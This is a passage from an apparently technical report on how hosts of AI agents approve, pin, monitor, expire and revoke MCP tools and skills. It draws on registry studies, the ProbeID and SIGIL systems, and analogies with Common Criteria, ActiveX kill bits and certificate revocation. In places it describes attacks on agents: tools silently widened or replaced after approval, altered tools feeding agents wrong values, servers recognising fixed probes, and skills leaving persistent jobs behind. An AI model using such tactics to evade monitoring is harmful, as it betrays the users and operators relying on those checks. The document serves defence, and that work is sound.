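Ameur and colleagues also examined what eight products do when an approved tool widens. For the four they could run, they built a server that widened its file reader partway through a session. The new version kept the same name and description but dropped the sandbox restriction and added an argument for a web address. The researchers neither observed nor found documentation that any of the eight products requires new approval for a widened tool, though they couldn't determine what happens in two of them, Claude Desktop and Cursor.

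VS Code, a code editor with an agent mode, identifies a tool by name, so an approval stays in effect after any change to the arguments. Claude Code's permission rules also match names, according to its documentation. The security scanner mcp-scan used to compare digests of tool descriptions only, so it gave no warning in the test.

Vercel's AI SDK, a kit for building agents, can detect changes to a tool if the developer turns on this feature. According to the source code shown by Socket, the SDK computes a digest from the tool's description, input schema and title. The developer has to store the digest and decide what to do when it changes. The digest doesn't cover the four hints, so a tool could lose its read-only label without triggering an alert.

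The July revision of the protocol gives hosts a better idea of when to check for changes to tools (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server specifies how long its list of tools stays fresh, and a host can fetch the list again when that time runs out and compare it with the approved one.

Directories differ more than hosts in which changes end a tool's approval. OpenAI used to lock a published tool's name, arguments and description until the developer resubmitted the tool for review, according to a rule quoted in the developer forum thread *Widget uri versioning and app resubmission*. It now scans published servers daily, according to its *Upload and submit your plugin*. It holds new tools back until they pass automated checks, and keeps a changed tool's old definition in place until the new one passes.

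OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* gives the example of a notes server whose search tool starts to accept a folder argument. Users keep the old search, without that argument, until the new definition passes the checks and automatically replaces the old one.

OpenAI's approval applies to a tool's published definition. OpenAI stores no copy of the server's code, and it tells developers that changes on the server take effect before a scan can find or approve them. A developer who changes only the code doesn't need a new review if the tool still fits its definition, but moving the server to a different hostname requires a new plugin and a new review.

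Anthropic's approval is looser and applies to the server as a whole. According to Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing*, a developer can add, change or remove tools without resubmitting, there is no scheduled re-review, and Claude uses the new tools from the next connection. Anthropic's directory policy mentions ongoing reviews, so someone may still examine a changed tool later. Until then, the "Verified" label may reflect a test of tools that the developer has since replaced.

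Approval of a server shouldn't extend to tools it adds later. The servers in the pilot added 907 tools over the period, more than the number of re-approvals under SchemaCaps. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), a proposed extension to the protocol, requires a host to keep a list of approved tools for each server and refuse to send calls to any other tool.

### Binding the reviewed code to the code that runs

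A re-approval rule is useful only if the host can tell when a tool has changed. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of the protocol's security, describes changeable tool definitions as a persistent vulnerability, because an attacker can publish a harmless tool and replace it once people trust it.

As one remedy, the author can sign each definition with a private cryptographic key, which lets the host confirm who issued it and that nobody has altered it since. *ETDI* (2025), a proposal by Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, combines signatures with version numbers. The signature covers the description, the argument format and a list of permissions, and any change to these requires a new version and a new approval. This stops an outsider from altering a tool, but the author can still sign a worse definition, or change the code behind a signed one without issuing a new version.

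Binding the code itself requires a digest of everything that the reviewer examined. Shen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills*, built a system called SIGIL that does this for skills. It gives each version an identifier,

skill_id = H(content ‖ developer ‖ previous version ‖ timestamp),

where H is a function that computes a digest and ‖ means joining the items together. An approval applies to one identifier. If the developer changes a word of the instructions or a line of code, the result has a different identifier and needs its own review by at least five auditors. The approved version stays available in the meantime, so users don't lose the skill while they wait.

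When an agent requests a skill, a separate loader fetches it from a registry whose records nobody can alter undetected. If the skill's file is on the user's computer, the loader recomputes the digest and refuses the file if the digest has changed. It also checks that the user has authorised the tools and data the skill declares. If a task needs several skills, by default they may use only the permissions they all share. The model chooses which skill to load but can't skip these checks.

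Shen and colleagues made 250 altered copies of 50 clean skills. The loader blocked all 250 because an altered file has a different digest. When the researchers submitted the altered skills as new versions, the audit rejected 95.1% of them. The second result matters more for users, since a skill's author can introduce a harmful change by publishing an update. The new digest triggers a review, and safety then depends on how good that review is.

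The checks added little delay, and loading took 52 to 158 milliseconds on average, depending on the registry. But SIGIL protects users only if the agent has no other way to load a skill. The digest also can't cover code that a skill downloads later or a remote service it calls.

Even when the right version is recorded, the host must also check that it received that version. Constantin (2026) reported in *Plugin4Shell* in September that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI had not verified that the plugins they installed were the pinned versions. Anthropic and OpenAI have fixed the flaw, Microsoft had not fixed it at the time of the report, and Google will not fix it because it is retiring Gemini CLI.

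### When pinning is too strict

Besides causing extra questions, pinning a tool to an approved version also keeps that version's flaws. The newer Git and DBHub releases reject calls that the older ones wrongly carried out, so anyone pinned to the older releases would miss the fix until somebody approved the update. For a security fix, a quick review of the changes is usually safer than waiting for a full one.

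Pinning can also stop work that would have been safe. Kim and Kang tested this with six calls that were waiting to run when the server's version changed. The new version would still have kept the resource private in three of them but would have made it public in the other three.

| Policy | Safe calls completed | Unsafe calls that ran |
|---|---|---|
| Run only on the original version | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
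| Approve the whole new release | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Check each call against the new version | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The third policy is Kim and Kang's own. When the model proposes a call, the host records which version the call was meant for and at most one possible replacement. The replacement qualifies only if an analysis of its source code shows that this call would have no effects outside the call's limits. For example, a request that explicitly asks for a private project can run on either version of GitHub's server, but one that gives only the project's name can't.

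Of these methods, this one comes closest to tying an approval to a tool's behaviour. It also takes the most preparation, because someone must write and review a profile of how each tool's code turns arguments into effects. Kim and Kang wrote four profiles, which handled 29 of 32 official releases without modification. The other three releases needed a person because the code's structure had changed. The method also requires access to the source code. Six calls are enough to illustrate how the policies differ, but too few to measure how often the difference matters.

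### Deciding what to review again

Most changes don't require repeating the whole review. For version 3.2.1, the engineer only read the changes and repeated the sandbox tests. If version 3.3 only adds an optional argument for choosing a queue, she needs to examine that argument and any code that changed with it. The host can keep rejecting any input except an eight-digit ticket number, so the new argument can't be used until she decides whether to approve it.

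Replacing the model shouldn't affect the ticket lookup's approval, because the lookup's limits hold for every permitted call, whichever model makes it. But if a company let an agent pay suppliers unattended because the agent had made thousands of test payments without error, those results depended partly on the old model's choices and are weak evidence of how the new one will behave.

A change of owner affects local and remote tools differently. If another company buys the software firm, the copy of the lookup on the broadband company's computers is still the one the engineer reviewed, and only later releases come from an owner she hasn't assessed. But the new owner of a remote server can change what the tool does on the day of the purchase, so the tool's approval should lapse until somebody has reviewed the new owner.

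The table applies to changes that somebody has noticed, whether from an announcement or from a comparison of digests.

| Change | The approval can continue if | Otherwise, review |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The digest is the same | The changed code and its effects, then repeat the sandbox tests |
| Dependency | The tool still installs the same exact versions | The new package's origin and changes, then repeat the sandbox tests |
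| Arguments | The new schema allows no new value and changes no default, or the host enforces the old limits | The worst that each new value or default can do |
| Description | The new text only corrects spelling or layout | Whether it matches the code, and whether it tries to steer the model |
| Owner | The tool runs locally and its code is unchanged | The new owner and every later release, or the whole service if it is remote |
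| Credential | The new one reaches nothing that the old one couldn't | What the tool could now read or change if its code were hostile |
| Model | The tool's limits hold for any call that a model could make | Any test result that depended on the old model's choices |
| Neighbouring tools | The session still meets the conditions on the record | What the tools can do in combination |

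## Renewal and monitoring when no change is announced

Suppose that in January 2027 the broadband company is still running version 3.2.1 of the ticket lookup. Its digest matches the engineer's record, and nobody has announced a change. Even so, her approval may no longer be justified, because it depends on several things outside the package.

The helpdesk is a remote service, and its operator could start including customers' payment details in a field that used to hold only their messages. The data could also change while the software stays the same, for example if the company starts sending legal complaints to the general support queue. Someone could discover a flaw that had always been in one of the tool's 38 packages. A new model could look up 6,000 tickets a day instead of 600, using only permitted arguments, and slow the helpdesk down for everyone else.

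### What the registry doesn't record

The official MCP registry keeps a record of each version that a server's author publishes. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected all 72,606 version records for the 21,643 servers listed in August and found that none contains a tool definition, because the registry's format has no field for one. A record describes the server as a whole, with the packages to install and the addresses of any remote endpoints. If an author adds an argument to a tool, the records can look the same before and after, so a host has to request the tool list from the server itself to see the difference.

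Kraishan used the fields that the registry does keep to compare consecutive versions of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, a total of 37,160 transitions. Of these servers, 51.1% changed their description, packages or endpoints at some point, and 40.6% made at least one "silent" change, in which the identifiers stayed the same but the meaning or destination changed.

The 40.6% is less alarming than it sounds because it counts any rewritten description as a silent change, even if the author only corrected a typing error. At some point, 36.4% of the servers had a new description. The changes are silent because the protocol doesn't notify hosts that already use the server, but each change came with a new version record, so anyone comparing the records could find it.

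The more serious finding is that 370 servers (4.2%) moved a remote endpoint to a different hostname while keeping their registry name. Kraishan thinks most were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor a host can distinguish a migration from a takeover. Kraishan recommends storing each version's tool definitions in the registry and requiring the user's consent to a new hostname. Until then, a host can record the hostname it first connected to and warn the user if it changes.

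Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a high-severity security finding in their source code. This could help a reviewer decide which servers to examine first, but it is weak evidence about any one server. The findings come from a pattern-matching scanner, and only 56% of a hand-checked sample were real. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the amount of code, although Kraishan found that larger projects had more findings.

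### How quickly registry entries go out of date

In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) followed the same registry for 89 days, from 30 April to 28 July. At each of 120 observations, Bharti computed one digest of each server's whole entry and another of its description. Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries and 3.3% of descriptions had changed. By 89 days the figures were 19.1% and 6.9%, but these are based on the much smaller registry of early May.

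The daily rate of change gives a misleading picture. On a typical day, 1.47% of entries changed. If each change affected a server at random, the share of entries changed after 30 days would be

1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ ≈ 36%,

which is three times the measured figure. The calculation fails because the same servers change repeatedly. Three-quarters of the servers never changed during the study, while the busiest 5% produced 61% of all changes.

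Bharti tested whether rechecking the servers that had changed most would catch later changes, ranking servers by their changes in the first part of the study. Even though changes were concentrated, rechecking the top 5% caught only about 20% of the previously seen servers whose description later changed.

A server's history helps predict its future. In one comparison, 13.8% of servers that had changed their description before did so again, compared with 2.8% of the others. But only 5.0% of servers had an earlier change. At those rates, in a group of 1,000 servers, about seven of the 50 with an earlier change and 27 of the 950 without one would change their description. Checking all 50 would therefore find seven of the 34, or about 20%. The rates come from the registry's older servers, so the close match is partly luck, but the reason for the low figure is the same. A bigger budget doesn't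 solve this, because the other 950 servers have no history to rank them by.

The ranking also leaves out servers that arrive later, which account for about half of all description changes. When Bharti counts them too, the top 5% includes only about 10% of the servers whose description changes. New servers' descriptions also change most often, and the rate in their first week is five to ten times the rate in their tenth. A reviewer with a long queue might therefore wait a few weeks before spending a day on a new server, and keep its approval prompts on in the meantime.

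Bharti prefers to review a description whenever its digest changes. This needs no prediction because a program can compare every digest and pass on only the descriptions that differ, about 39 a day across the registry. Bharti would also periodically recheck every server, whether or not anything seems to have changed. These full sweeps pick up new servers, which have no earlier digest to compare, and limit how long a missed change can go unnoticed. For about 19,000 servers, a weekly sweep means 2,700 reviews a day and a monthly one means 630.

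Bharti's own scanner had stored 18,543 verdicts on server descriptions, and 747 of them applied to a description that the server no longer used. Only 13 of the 747 had passed their expiry date, so expiry dates alone would have been a poor substitute for digest checks. About half of the 747 were already out of date when issued, because the scanner was reading an old copy of the registry. It no longer issues verdicts from copies more than 24 hours old. Bharti hasn't released this database, so nobody else can check the counts.

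The study examined registry text, not live tools. The description is a summary of at most 100 characters, and a server can replace all its tools without changing it. The 3.3% figure therefore does not show how often tools change, and a server whose entry never changed may still need a new review.

### Replaying test calls

*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tests live tools. When someone approves a tool, the system generates test calls (probes) from the tool's input schema and records the answers. Later it repeats some of the probes and compares the new answers with the recorded ones, ignoring fields that are expected to vary, such as timestamps. If the answers differ by more than a set threshold, the system refuses to use the tool.

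The researchers probed 59 read-only tools on 16 real servers and recorded the responses, then replayed the probes 11 times over 11 weeks. Seven tools' responses changed by more than their normal variation, although every server's recorded version stayed the same.

| Tools that changed | What changed | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Three weather tools | Readings and forecasts | The weather |
| One recommender of AWS documentation | Its recommendations, until by day 55 they differed as much as the measure allows | The service behind it, for an unknown reason |
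| Two file tools and one demonstration tool | Error messages for invalid requests | A reinstallation of the same version, which didn't fix the version of a library it uses |

Chen and colleagues found no sign of malice in any of these changes, and a working weather tool's answers should change over eleven weeks. For tools with changing data, probes work better if they request something stable, such as data for a past date, or check only which fields the tool returns.

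Another file tool changed because somebody had renamed a folder on the test machine. The rename left a link from the old name to the new one, so the tool began to list a second folder it was allowed to open. The researchers left this tool out of the seven because the server itself hadn't changed. But someone who had approved the tool for one folder would want to know about this change in its environment.

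The team also tested whether ProbeID could protect an agent from altered tools. They gave an agent the same 16 tasks with the original tools and with replacements that had the same names and descriptions but returned some wrong values. They ran both versions with and without ProbeID, then repeated the agent's calls on the original tools to see which answers had been wrong.

| Tools and protection | Calls checked | Calls with wrong values | Tasks that received a wrong value | Calls refused |
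|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no ProbeID | 1,388 | 0 | 0 of 16 | 0 |
| Original, with ProbeID | 1,347 | 0 | 0 of 16 | 0 |
| Altered, no ProbeID | 1,476 | 93 | 15 of 16 | 0 |
| Altered, with ProbeID | 1,159 | 20 | 9 of 16 | 102 |

ProbeID reduced the calls with wrong values from 93 to 20 and refused 102 calls. The agent made different calls in each run, so the difference of 73 isn't an exact count of errors prevented, but two repetitions gave similar results. The number of tasks that received at least one wrong value fell from 15 to nine. By the benchmark's own measure, the agent completed all 16 tasks in every run, so the protection didn't cause any task to fail.

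Task success is too lenient a measure to be conclusive. It also counted the 15 tasks with wrong values as successes, along with one task in which ProbeID had refused all seven calls to the altered tools. A company that monitored its agents by task success would have missed both the altered tools and the refusals.

All 20 remaining errors came from two tools that the probes couldn't test properly. One calculates a property of a stored table of numbers, but the probes named tables that didn't exist, so the original and the replacement returned the same error. The other had only seven distinct probes, none of which ran an altered calculation. A person who understood the tools could have written better probes, but repeating the same ones wouldn't have helped.

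Using more probes improves the chance of detecting a change only if the probes can trigger the changed behaviour. As with clean test runs, a small sample can easily miss a rare fault. If 5% of an altered tool's answers differ, 32 random probes have an 81% chance of exposing the change, but if only 1% differ, the chance is 28%. Using a new random sample of 32 each day would raise that 28% to about 89% after a week. The sample should stay secret, because a server's dishonest operator could recognise a fixed set of probes and have the server answer only those correctly.

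ProbeID used about 500 probes for each check in the main test. A simpler rule that checked only whether each answer was identical used at most 32 probes and did about as well, with 22 wrong decisions across eight tasks. However, the researchers chose this setting after seeing earlier results. When they applied it to the real tools, it flagged only three of the seven that had changed, mainly because some of the others had a single recorded probe.

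Probes run the tool, so test payments must go to a test system and test deletions must run on a disposable copy. Probes also show only what the tool returns, so no number of them would have caught the hidden analytics call in version 3.2.0 of the ticket lookup.

### How Common Criteria certificates age

Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards, some certificates used to have no end date, so they could remain valid after the evidence behind them was out of date. Since June 2019, certificates have been valid for five years by default, after which the product moves to an archive list.

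CCDB's *Certificate validity* (2021), from the standard's development board, treats a certificate as technically valid only when issued, because nobody can predict new methods of attack. The five years are an administrative period for listing products and keeping records, not a claim that a product stays secure throughout. Users remain responsible for deciding whether a product is still suitable.

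CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021) sets out what can happen to a certificate after it is issued.

| Process | When it applies | Who does the work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | A change with little effect on the evidence | Mostly the developer, whose analysis the certifying authority reviews | The certificate also covers the new version |
| Re-evaluation | A change that affects the evidence | An independent evaluator | A new certificate if the product passes |
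| Re-assessment | The product is the same but attacks have changed | An independent evaluator, who updates the vulnerability analysis | The certificate's validity may be extended |

Maintenance generally stops two years after certification, and it gives no assurance against attacks discovered since the certification. The rules for comparing versions of an AI tool have the same limit, because a tool that has matched its approved digest every day for two years may have a weakness that nobody knew about at the time of the review. Small changes can also add up, so CCDB treats a set of minor changes as major if their combined effect on security is large.

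If a product fails re-assessment and the certificate's holder publishes the report, the certificate keeps its original end date and the product's lower level of resistance becomes public. If the holder doesn't publish the report, the certificate moves to the archive. A buyer who reads a published report can take the lower level into account, but a host that checks only the date would keep running the tool.

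The European Union's version of the scheme is stricter, which suits unattended tools better. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* provides for withdrawing a certificate after a failed re-assessment, though the certification body may issue another with a different scope. The earlier *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* has the certification body set each certificate's validity period according to the product's characteristics, up to five years unless a national authority approves longer.

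In Japan, IPA, the agency that runs the national scheme, requires holders to apply for re-assessment three months before a certificate expires, which leaves time for the work. By contrast, PSA Certified's *Certificate Validity* describes hardware and software certificates that never expire. PSA Certified recommends that holders consider renewal every year and leaves readers to judge how much to trust an older certificate. That can work for a purchasing manager, but nobody reads a certificate when a host runs an unattended call, so the host needs an expiry date that it can enforce.

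Five years is too long a certificate term for most AI tools. The EU rules require products sold under a certificate to be strictly identical to the one evaluated, but the operator of a remote server can replace the evaluated program the next day.

### Setting expiry dates by consequence

A review costs money each time, but a longer gap between reviews gives a harmful change more time to do damage. Let *k* be the cost of a review, *c* the yearly chance of a harmful change that only a review would find, and *d* the daily loss until somebody finds it. With a review every *T* days, a change goes unnoticed for *T*/2 days on average. The yearly cost of reviews and losses together is

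365*k*/*T* + *cdT*/2,

which is lowest when

*T* = √(730*k*/(*cd*)).

For the agent that pays approved suppliers up to $1,000 a day without a prompt, the best interval is about 76 days if a review costs $400 and *c* is 5%. With the same review cost and *c*, the formula gives more than six years for a tool that searches public manuals, where wrong answers might waste $1 of staff time a day. Nobody can estimate the chance of a harmful change six years ahead, so a limit of one year is more sensible for that tool. These figures are invented. Because the formula uses a square root, a value of *c* that is four times too low only doubles the interval.

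By the same calculation, automatic checks should run much more often than full reviews. If a set of probes costs $0.50 to run and would catch harmful changes that also have a 5% chance of occurring each year, the best interval for the payment tool is under three days. But the formula assumes that losses build up gradually. If a tool could do all its damage in the first hour, no expiry date is early enough, and protection has to come from a hard limit such as the cap on payments.

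The following schedule assumes that a company approves both tools on 7 October 2026. The manual search runs on its vendor's server and needs no credentials. The payment tool runs on the company's own computers and contacts a payment provider.

| | Manual search (low consequence) | Supplier payments (high consequence) |
|---|---|---|
| Approval expires | 7 October 2027 | 6 December 2026 |
| Renewal work starts | 7 September 2027 | 15 November 2026 |
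| Definition and hostname checks | Whenever the host fetches the tool list | The same, plus the code's digest before each payment |
| Probes | 10 a week | 32 a day on the provider's test system, newly sampled |
| Monitoring | Weekly report of connections and number of searches | Immediate alert for any unlisted payee, file or connection |
| Full sweep of the conditions on the record | Every six months | Every two weeks |
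| New model | Continue, and watch the number of searches | Restore prompts until the company repeats its payment tests |
| Newly reported flaw or attack | Assess within a month | Restore prompts until someone confirms that it doesn't apply |

The ticket lookup's six-month approval falls between the two because the tool handles personal data but can't change anything. The sweep matters for conditions that no digest covers, such as the contents of the support queue, the key's permissions and the other tools the agent can use.

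Monitoring compares what a tool does with the accepted effects listed on its certification record. If the ticket lookup tries to contact any address other than the helpdesk's, the monitor should raise an alarm and suspend unattended execution while the owner investigates. With a remote tool, the company can record only what it sends to the tool and receives back. It could also create a dummy customer with an email address used nowhere else, so that a message to that address would show that someone had passed the data on.

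A lack of alarms can also mean that the monitor has stopped working. Bharti's scanner kept issuing verdicts from an old copy of the registry, and a probe program could also fail unnoticed. The host should therefore treat a missing result as a failed check. If the payment tool's daily probes have returned no results for two days, the host should restore the tool's approval prompts.

The host should also restore the prompts automatically when an approval expires. The tool remains available, so a late renewal adds some clicks but doesn't stop people's work. But calls from background jobs with nobody to answer a prompt should wait or fail. Spreading out the expiry dates also helps, because new prompts from twenty tools on the same morning would encourage people to approve without reading.

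Renewal needs new evidence. An uneventful period is weak evidence of security if nobody was looking for problems, so the reviewer should examine the probe results, the monitoring records and any attacks reported since the last review. If the review of the payment tool isn't finished by 6 December, the company's accountants go back to approving each payment until it is.

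## What to do when an approved tool proves unsafe

Sooner or later a monitor, a renewal review or a report from outside the company will show that a tool approved to run unattended isn't safe. The company then has to stop the harm, find out what the tool has already done, and decide whether it can ever run unattended again.

### Why the approval failed

One symptom can have several causes. Suppose a trainee at the broadband company asks the agent about a ticket and receives a customer's legal complaint, which trainees shouldn't see.

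| Cause | What might have happened | Repair | What else to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A defect present at the review | After staff move a ticket to the legal queue, the lookup can still return its saved copy for up to an hour | The software firm fixes the code and the engineer tests the fix | Other tools that save copies |
| A harmful update | A new version keeps its saved copies for good | The company returns to the reviewed version | Everything else from the same author |
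| Changed surroundings | The company started sending legal complaints to the general queue | The company moves the complaints and leaves the code alone | Other tools that read this queue |
| A classification that was wrong from the start | The general queue always held legal complaints, and the engineer assumed that all staff could read them | The company requires approval for lookups, or limits who can use the agent | Other approvals based on the same assumption |

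The company can suspend the tool straight away, but it needs to know the cause of the problem before it accepts a repair. A new version from the software firm would not help if the complaint was misdirected or an assumption was mistaken.

### Restoring the prompt or blocking the tool

Microsoft had to choose between these measures in the 1990s for ActiveX controls, small programs that a web page could run in Internet Explorer. A control's author could mark it "safe for scripting", which let web pages run it without the user's approval. *Office 2000 UA Control incorrectly marked safe for scripting* (2000), from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, describes the marking as the author's assertion that an intruder can't use the control to do damage. A read-only hint has much the same role when a host skips approval prompts because of it.

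Microsoft (1999) released a patch for two controls that had been wrongly marked as safe. One of them, scriptlet.typelib, helped developers build software components but could create and change files on the user's computer. The patch removed its marking, so the browser once again asked before loading it. The other, Eyedog, could read details of the computer's settings and had a flaw that an attacker could exploit. The patch set its "kill bit", which stops Internet Explorer from loading a control at all.

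The bulletin doesn't explain why the two controls got different treatment. A sensible reason is that a person can decide from a prompt whether a web page should be creating files, but not whether it is about to exploit a flaw.

Restoring the approval prompt is reasonable when the person answering it can recognize a harmful call, such as an email to the wrong recipient. It doesn't help if an email tool secretly copies every message to a stranger, because the prompt will show the correct recipient and text. The company should block that tool. If nobody knows the cause yet, blocking is safer, and most teams can manage without one tool for a day.

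Even when a patch restores the approval prompt, a user can still accept it. CERT/CC's *Exploitation of "Scriptlet.Typelib" ActiveX Control* (2000) warned that people who had installed the patch could still let the control run. Nine months after the patch, CERT/CC was still receiving reports of new infections by an email virus that used the control. The notice doesn't report how many victims had the patch. Unpatched computers ran the control without a prompt, so slow patching probably explains more of the infections than careless approval does.

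Removing a tool's dangerous functions can also let it run unattended again. An Office 2000 control that demonstrated features for the help system could also turn off warnings about macros, small programs inside documents. According to CERT/CC, Microsoft replaced it with a version that lacked the dangerous functions and marked the new version safe for scripting. As a result, users lost the help system's "Show Me" feature.

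### The response in order

Suppose the broadband company has another agent that sends customers roughly 400 emails a day about engineers' visits. A colleague has switched off pinning for the email tool, and on 1 March 2027 the tool's host installs a new version that copies every message to an unknown address. The tool's monitor has stopped working, so nobody notices until a customer complains on the morning of 13 March.

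1. **Suspend the tool.** The engineer blocks the tool on every computer, because a prompt wouldn't reveal the hidden copies. She stops scheduled jobs as well.
2. **Preserve the evidence.** She saves the logs, the settings and a copy of the installed package before anyone uninstalls it. The author may delete the package from the public registry, and she may then be unable to download it again.
3. **Find the affected computers and calls.** The next part of this example covers the records she needs.
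4. **Replace the credentials.** The company issues new keys for every account the tool could reach. It does this after blocking the tool, since a harmful tool that is still running could read the new keys too.
5. **Look for leftovers.** Uninstalling a tool doesn't always end its effects. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes malicious skills on ClawHub that set up scheduled jobs, which kept an attacker's connection open after the user removed the skill.
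6. **Undo what can be undone.** Staff can restore files and cancel bookings. They can't recall the copied emails, but they can change any door code that a message contained.
7. **Tell people.** Customers need to know what leaked and what they should do about it. The package registry and other users of the tool need the version number and a way to recognise the harm.
8. **Review similar approvals.** If the update got in because pinning was off, the engineer checks which other tools have it off.
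9. **Decide whether to reinstate the tool.**

The eighth step, checking the other labels, is easy to skip once the immediate problem is over. But one wrong label is some evidence that whoever assigns the labels is making mistakes. The two controls that Microsoft patched in 1999 had nothing in common except the wrong marking, and the Office control was found with the same mistake the following May.

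Before reinstating the tool, the company should know what made it unsafe, and someone who did not write the fix should repeat the harmful call and confirm that it now fails. Every host should refuse the old version. The new approval should run for a shorter time than the last one, with a tested monitor. If the author added the hidden copies on purpose, these steps are not enough, and the company should drop that author's software and treat any replacement as a new tool.

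### Finding 4,800 calls

The email tool was unsafe for 12 days at 400 calls a day, so the company has to examine 4,800 calls. It knows that number only because it kept records, and better records would reduce the work.

| Record | What it shows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Installation log | When each computer received the new version | The harm began on 1 March |
| Host's call log | The time, arguments and session of each call | A list of 4,800 calls |
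| Digest stored with each call | Which version ran | One of four computers never installed the update, which clears its 1,200 calls |
| Email provider's delivery log | Where each message went | Copies of the other 3,600 messages, and none before March |
| Message templates | What each message contained | 300 of the 3,600 included a code for a building's front door |

The engineer starts with the 300 messages that contained door codes. At two minutes per call, reading these takes ten hours, while reading all 4,800 would take 160.

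Without an installation log or delivery log, the company would have to check every call since the tool's approval. For an approval on 1 December, that means 40,800 calls over 102 days. If the host deleted its call log after a week, 2,800 of the 4,800 calls would remain, and the company would have to assume the worst about the other 2,000. Logs should therefore last at least as long as the approval.

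Keeping call logs for a long time creates a security risk, because they contain customers' details. The email tool uses fixed templates, so the host could record a template number and a customer number for each message instead of a second copy of the text. The engineer could rebuild the message from those numbers.

Anyone investigating an unsafe tool needs records that the tool didn't write, because a dishonest author controls what the tool's own log contains. The provider's delivery log is more reliable, as long as the tool's credential can't change it.

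### How the kill bit reached computers

Blocking an unsafe tool on four computers takes a morning. When thousands of organisations use the same tool, someone has to get the revocation of its approval to all their computers.

Microsoft's *The Kill-Bit FAQ* (2008) explains how the company blocked unsafe ActiveX controls. Each control had an identifier, and a kill bit was an entry for that identifier in the computer's settings. Microsoft distributed kill bits with its security updates. A control with a kill bit stayed blocked even if its author had marked it "safe for scripting".

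Even users who had a fixed version of a control needed the kill bit. A malicious web page could offer the old version, whose signature identified the publisher and remained valid after the control proved dangerous. If the user had previously chosen to always trust that publisher, the old version could install silently. Microsoft therefore advised developers to give a fixed control a new identifier, and Internet Explorer could redirect web pages from the old identifier to the new one.

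Blocking the digest of each unsafe version, rather than the tool's name, lets an AI host still run the fixed version. It also stops someone from going back to an unsafe version by mistake.

A kill bit worked only in programs that checked for it. Internet Explorer checked, as did Office for objects embedded in documents, but other programs could still load the blocked control. Even Internet Explorer's check was faulty at one point, according to CERT/CC's *Microsoft Internet Explorer does not honor ActiveX kill bit* (2006). Microsoft recommended fixing the code as well as setting the kill bit, to protect users of programs that didn't check.

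The flaw could also be in a separate file that the control used. Microsoft warned that a new control might then load the old, vulnerable file if someone put it back on the computer. AI tools have the same problem with their dependencies. Blocking one tool doesn't block others that contain the same faulty package, so a revocation should name the package as well.

After flaws were reported in an ActiveX control that Sony had released to remove its own hidden software, Reavey (2005), in *Disabling an ActiveX*, reminded users that they could block the control themselves by setting its kill bit, without waiting for Microsoft. A company that finds a harmful AI tool needs the same power to block it on its own hosts, because the tool's author or the registry may take days to act.

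### When a host can't check whether an approval still stands

Browsers have a similar problem with the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. If someone steals a site's private key, the issuer can revoke the certificate before it expires, but the browser has to find out. One method is to ask the issuer about each certificate. If no answer comes, the browser can refuse the certificate (hard-fail) or accept it (soft-fail).

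ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), a blog post by a Chrome developer, explains why browsers chose soft-fail. Connections are unreliable, and hotel networks often block the check until a guest logs in. With hard-fail, an attacker could also make many websites unreachable by overloading the service that answers the checks.

But soft-fail gives little protection. ImperialViolet (2012) compared it to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". To use a stolen certificate, an attacker generally has to intercept the victim's traffic, and someone who can do that can usually block the revocation check too.

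This argument applies less strongly to AI tools. ImperialViolet makes an exception for signed programs, because someone who emails a harmful program usually can't interfere with the recipient's connection. The author of a harmful tool normally can't either until the tool starts. After that, a tool with the user's full permissions might be able to tamper with the check, so the host should run the check somewhere the tool can't reach.

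If the service doesn't answer, a host can restore approval prompts, as it would for a missing probe result. If the tool handles secrets, the host should refuse the call instead, since a prompt won't show whether the tool is secretly copying them. A tool the host has already blocked should stay blocked, whether or not the service answers.

Certificate issuers can also make certificates expire sooner. *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* (McPherrin, 2026) announced that Let's Encrypt offers certificates that last 160 hours. McPherrin writes that revocation is so unreliable that a stolen key could otherwise remain useful for as long as 90 days. The shorter certificates are optional because not everyone has automated renewal.

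Nobody can repeat a full security review every six days. ImperialViolet suggests a compromise for websites, in which a certificate lasts for years but works only with a recent statement that it is still valid. For an AI tool, the review could last six months while the host requires a new signed statement every day. To withdraw approval, the certifier would stop issuing statements. A tool that runs 400 times a day could then run at most about 400 more times. The limit would be about 2,700 if each statement lasted 160 hours, and about 73,000 with only a six-month expiry date.

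The remaining method is to send every host the whole list of revocations. Mozilla's *CRLite* describes how the Firefox browser does this for about four million revoked certificates. Firefox updates the list every 12 hours and downloads an average of 300 kilobytes a day. Chrome's hand-picked list covers about 1% of revocations. A local list also keeps browsing private, because the browser doesn't ask anyone about the sites a person visits. It also makes it more practical to refuse certificates whose status is unknown, which Mozilla prefers to do wherever possible, according to its *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox*.

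Size wouldn't be an obstacle to keeping a list of unsafe AI tools. A common kind of digest takes up 32 bytes, so a list with one digest for every version record that Kraishan found in the official MCP registry would take up about 2.3 megabytes.

Mozilla includes all revocations partly because about half of them come without a reason, so the browser can't tell revocations for stolen keys from routine ones. A revocation for an AI tool should state its cause, because every user needs to examine past calls after a harmful update, but nobody needs to when the author has only retired an old version.

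### What registries and marketplaces can withdraw

The official MCP Registry doesn't send hosts such a list. Its *Moderation policy* says that it removes illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work. To remove a server, the registry changes the server's status to "deleted" and normally keeps the record available. Catalogues that copy the registry may then drop the server, but the policy doesn't require them to, and it tells them to assume little or no moderation.

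A quick deletion from the registry might not reach most users quickly, because they would get their information from copies. A developer who works on two of Microsoft's software catalogues raised this weakness in *Data replication model, and fast takedown of nasty servers*, a discussion on the registry's project page.

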